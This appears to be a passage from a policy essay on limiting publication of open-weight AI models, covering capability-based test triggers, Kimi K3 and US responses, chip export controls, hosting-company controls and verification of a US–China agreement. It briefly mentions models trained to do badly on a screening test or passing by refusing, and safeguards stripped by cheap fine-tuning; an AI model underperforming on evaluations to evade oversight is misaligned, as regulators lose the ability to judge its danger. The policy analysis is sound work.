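A trigger based on tested capability targets the danger directly, but no one knows whether the rule applies until someone tests the model, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule has little reason to test thoroughly. The developer also needs to know which capabilities would trigger the rule. The 2026 federal review makes this hard, because its key terms are undefined and the executive order makes the process for measuring cyber capability classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking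 ability could help attackers or let developers train their models for the test. The government could still state publicly what kind of attack concerns it and how much help from a model would be too much.

Lawmakers can use both triggers, with a cheap one to select models for a full test and the result of that test to determine whether a model may be published. Suppose developers plan to publish 1,000 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Forty models, including 7 of the dangerous ones, are above a computing threshold. A full test costs $500,000, misses one dangerous model in ten and never fails a harmless one. A quick automated test costs $2,000 and flags 30 of the 960 models below the threshold, including the 3 dangerous ones.

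| Rule | Cost of testing | Dangerous models stopped, on average | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid every model above the threshold | None | 7 of 10 | 33 |
| Fully test every model | $500 million | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Fully test models above the threshold | $20 million | 6.3 of 10 | 0 |
| Also fully test smaller models that the quick test flags | About $37 million | 9 of 10 | 0 |

The last rule stops as many dangerous models as testing everything, for less than a tenth of the cost. The EU AI Act is somewhat similar because the Commission can add a model below the computing threshold to its list of models with systemic risk if the model's capabilities justify it, an option the American export rule lacked.

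The quick test is less reliable than the numbers make it look, and would probably miss some dangerous models in practice. Developers might also train their models to do badly on it, or a model might pass by refusing to answer. Regulators could reduce these problems by running the quick test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and by giving the full test to a few randomly chosen models that the quick test didn't flag. If those turned out to be dangerous, regulators would know the quick test needed replacing.

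## Limiting one owner when others keep publishing

An American law binds only developers that American courts can reach, however well Congress chooses its trigger. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and copies of a published model stay in circulation whatever any government decides. Opponents of limits conclude that a national limit would hold back domestic companies while attackers used foreign models. This is the strongest practical objection to limiting publication. Its force depends on whether an equally dangerous model is already public, soon will be, or is still beyond what any other developer can build.

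### When a national limit still helps

If people can already download an equally dangerous model, forbidding an American company to publish another does very little to hinder attackers and deprives honest users of a domestic alternative. The limit is worth keeping only if the American model would give attackers a significant advantage, such as running on much cheaper machines.

If a foreign rival will soon publish an equal model, a limit delays public access to that capability, probably by a few months, judging by how far open models have trailed closed ones. The delay is worth having if defenders use it to repair software. Officials should not treat a forecast of rival publication as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication would add 2 units of harm a month. There is an even chance that a foreign company will publish an equal model in 6 months, and otherwise nobody will for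 24 months. An official who assumes the 6-month wait will expect the limit to prevent 12 units of harm. But the average wait is 15 months, so the limit prevents 30 units on average.

Publishing the American model could also help the rival catch up. A foreign developer with the weights could study them, build on them and train its own models on as much of the model's output as it wanted, and no company could cut off its access. A limit on publication therefore slows some of the competitors whose releases are said to make the limit pointless.

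The objection is weakest when one owner is alone at the frontier, because no foreign company has an equivalent model to publish. Some American companies may be in this position with models they haven't released. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones, that the gap is probably widening, and that open models are therefore not the urgent danger. But the same gap would make publishing one of those internal models more serious. A lead can disappear quickly, so a limit that depends on a lead should be reviewed whenever a competitor catches up.

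### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested how Washington would respond to a foreign model whose publication it could not stop. The company launched K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Within days it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on July 27.

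K3 was close to the frontier in general ability. AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 was much further behind at hacking, but the British and American government institutes that tested it found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

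The White House complained mainly about how Moonshot had built the model. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had gained access in Thailand to servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Nvidia's boss disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). The Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Chinese firms were getting advanced American chips, according to Schwartz in The Information.

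Officials considered several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also "on the table", according to Lawfare.

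The administration had already held back from one of these measures. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was waiting to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing them might not have kept Americans from using their models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, but Hugging Face still used the company's GLM-5.2 model to respond to the July break-in.

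*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither listed the companies over distillation nor imposed a general ban. Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law when Zhou wrote, would restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using the models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would stop the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese developers, or fine-tuned, distilled or merged versions of those models. Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

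In November the administration was considering an even milder measure, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters described this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

### Whether to ban the use of foreign models

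Dario Amodei objects to a ban on American use because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In his July statement for Anthropic, he says misuse by criminals is only his second-greatest concern. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a ban wouldn't help with that either. He writes that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

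A ban would also leave the model available everywhere else. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that developers in other countries would keep using Chinese models, which would put American researchers at a disadvantage. It also says a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued for restrictions after studying how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool adopted Chinese models. Their main concern is dependence. They compare the models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after a congressional committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees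 expect models to be harder to find than equipment because people can download, alter and rename them before building them into other products. They also warn that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal.

The committees also raise a security argument, noting that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

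The South Korean attack is poor evidence for banning the use of models. Someone willing to rob a bank would not have obeyed a rule about which models businesses may run, and an American rule would not have applied in Seoul. The attack is better evidence for limiting what developers publish, or for improving banks' defenses.

Amodei's argument doesn't address the worry about dependence, though. If a water company uses a model with a hidden fault, the public may suffer even if the company is honest. This risk is a good reason to keep untrusted models out of a few sensitive places. The committee recommendations that Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* are mostly of this kind. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, have companies list the AI components in their products, and support American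 open-weight models as an alternative.

The Huawei comparison is also imperfect because a company keeps a model it has downloaded even if the supplier turns hostile. A hidden fault is the more serious problem, and it can occur in a model from any country.

### What Beijing may do

China's policy on open weights is less settled than its companies' releases suggest. People who object to limits because foreign developers publish weights usually assume that Chinese companies will continue regardless of what Americans do. According to an article in Lawfare, it is a fallacy that the United States can't regulate AI at home because China won't.

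In a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and also for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and security. He has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably found the risks acceptable.

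Beijing has practical reasons to allow publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing lets developers around the world help improve Chinese models. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. Government offices, banks and the military can run the models offline on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models hardly affects China's security, because few people can run them at scale and the United States, which has the capacity to do so, already has better models.

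Some Chinese scholars want more control. At a roundtable held by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with regulators.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would keep core technology that bears on national security closed, with narrow exceptions.

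Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to the public. The Ministry of Commerce had also met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. A July episode of the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that the talks covered sending weights and training data abroad.

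None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. China's October draft of export controls went further. The draft and DeepSeek's own release policy make it less safe to assume that Chinese companies will never stop publishing dangerous models, though neither shows that they will.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to intervene, since the government already watches online life closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that AI had helped someone design a pathogen might. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may expect the Americans to meet new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. Officials might instead respond with data filtering or stronger refusals and let publication continue.

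Companies can also close their models for business reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, then returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

If China limited publication, it would do so to protect its own interests. It might tolerate a model that was dangerous to foreign banks but added little to the threats China already faced. An epidemic would threaten China as much as any other country, so a Chinese limit is more likely for biology than for hacking. If Webster is right that Chinese officials look to American experience for warnings, a well-documented American test result could also influence them.

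### Controls on chips and computing power

Governments that can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still be able to delay it. If export controls work only at certain chokepoints, as Khawam argues, the most promising ones come before release, when a developer needs chips and computing power for training. Export controls have historically fared far worse with software and data than with physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

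Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He sees this mainly as a way to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, but adds that it would also hamper the training of models outside American jurisdiction.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that export controls limited the computing power of Chinese companies but didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing competitive models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access through cloud companies as a "path of least resistance" around the controls. The House Select Committee on the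 CCP also found that China was using the cloud to get around them.

The Commerce Department has since tried to close that route. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A week later, Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* reported that limits on chips and distillation might delay the releases of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 into 2027, and that Moonshot thought the time between its major releases could double.

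Doubling that interval would help defenders, but the average wait would grow by only half as much as the interval. Suppose Moonshot publishes a major model every 6 months, and a closed American model gains a new ability at some random point in between. On average, 3 months pass before Moonshot's next release. If the interval grows to 12 months, the average wait is 6 months, so defenders gain 3 months. They would gain more if the shortage also made each new model weaker, and less if another company published a model in the meantime.

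Chip controls may delay a Chinese model, but they may also make its developer more likely to publish it. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3, and publishing the weights let other companies run it on their own machines. A company with plenty of servers could earn more by keeping its best model's weights private.

Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time in the race between the two countries but can't determine who leads in AI. That is a serious criticism if the aim is a permanent lead, but for someone trying to protect hospitals and banks from a newly published model, more time is most of what a control could provide.

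Limits on distillation also slow other developers' efforts to catch up. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. In October, Anthropic reported new defenses that reduced the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Zhou, Anthropic asked other American providers to do the same, because otherwise the copying would move to the service with the weakest protection. None of these defenses would work on a model whose weights were public.

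### Control through hosting companies

Some hosting companies store weights for people to download, while others run models for customers. Governments have much less to gain from controlling the companies that store weights, because a model that Hugging Face removed could reappear on a site in another country, perhaps under a new name.

Companies that run models are more useful to regulate, because few people can run the largest models themselves. Just holding Kimi K3's files takes at least eight chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want to use K3 have to go through a host, which can check its customers, filter their requests and keep records. These measures would restore many of the safeguards that publication removes, at least for those users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, also says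 that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act.

Moonshot made the companies that host its K3 model easier to regulate by trying to earn money from them. K3's license requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. The technology blog Interconnected notes that the US government could treat such an agreement as a transaction and block it, or put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Downloads that involve no separate agreement are harder to prohibit. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that the law might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information. American officials would therefore have less power over a model that DeepSeek published under the MIT license, which requires no such agreement.

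A host can't stop a spy agency or a well-funded criminal group from running a model on its own machines, and controls on hosts will help less as smaller models become dangerous. Strict rules could also drive customers to foreign hosts with no filters. A government would probably achieve more by requiring hosts to apply safeguards to dangerous open models than by banning hosts from offering them.

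### What an agreement among states would have to verify

Only an agreement that includes China could deal with the objection directly, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither meeting appears to have produced a commitment on open weights.

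An agreement not to publish dangerous weights would be easier to check than an agreement not to develop them. A government can hide a training project, but other states can see a public release, download the model and test it the same day. But by then it's too late to prevent the harm, so the agreement would also need checks before release.

The states would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at a model that matches an expert virologist, which is a reasonable place to start because both states could test for it. They would need to test the model after hostile fine-tuning, but a developer would be reluctant to give its weights to a foreign rival. Inspectors from both states could instead supervise the test on the developer's machines.

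Each side would also want to know that the published model was the one inspectors had tested. They could record the tested model's cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does, and compare it with the hash of the published version. Fine-tuning would change the hash even if the model remained just as dangerous, so developers would have to submit major new versions for testing.

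The security of withheld weights would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. A government could arrange a leak and blame thieves. If the leaked file was an exact copy, investigators could use its hash to identify the model but not the person who released it. The agreement could require developers to meet a common security standard and allow inspections, but companies and intelligence agencies would resist letting foreigners examine their defenses.

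The United States and China would also have to include any other country whose developers could train an equally dangerous model. Records of large chip purchases would help identify these countries, though less reliably as training becomes more efficient. The agreement wouldn't have to cover models that governments keep for themselves. This exemption would leave Amodei's greatest worry unresolved but make the agreement easier to accept, since neither military would have to reveal what it had built.
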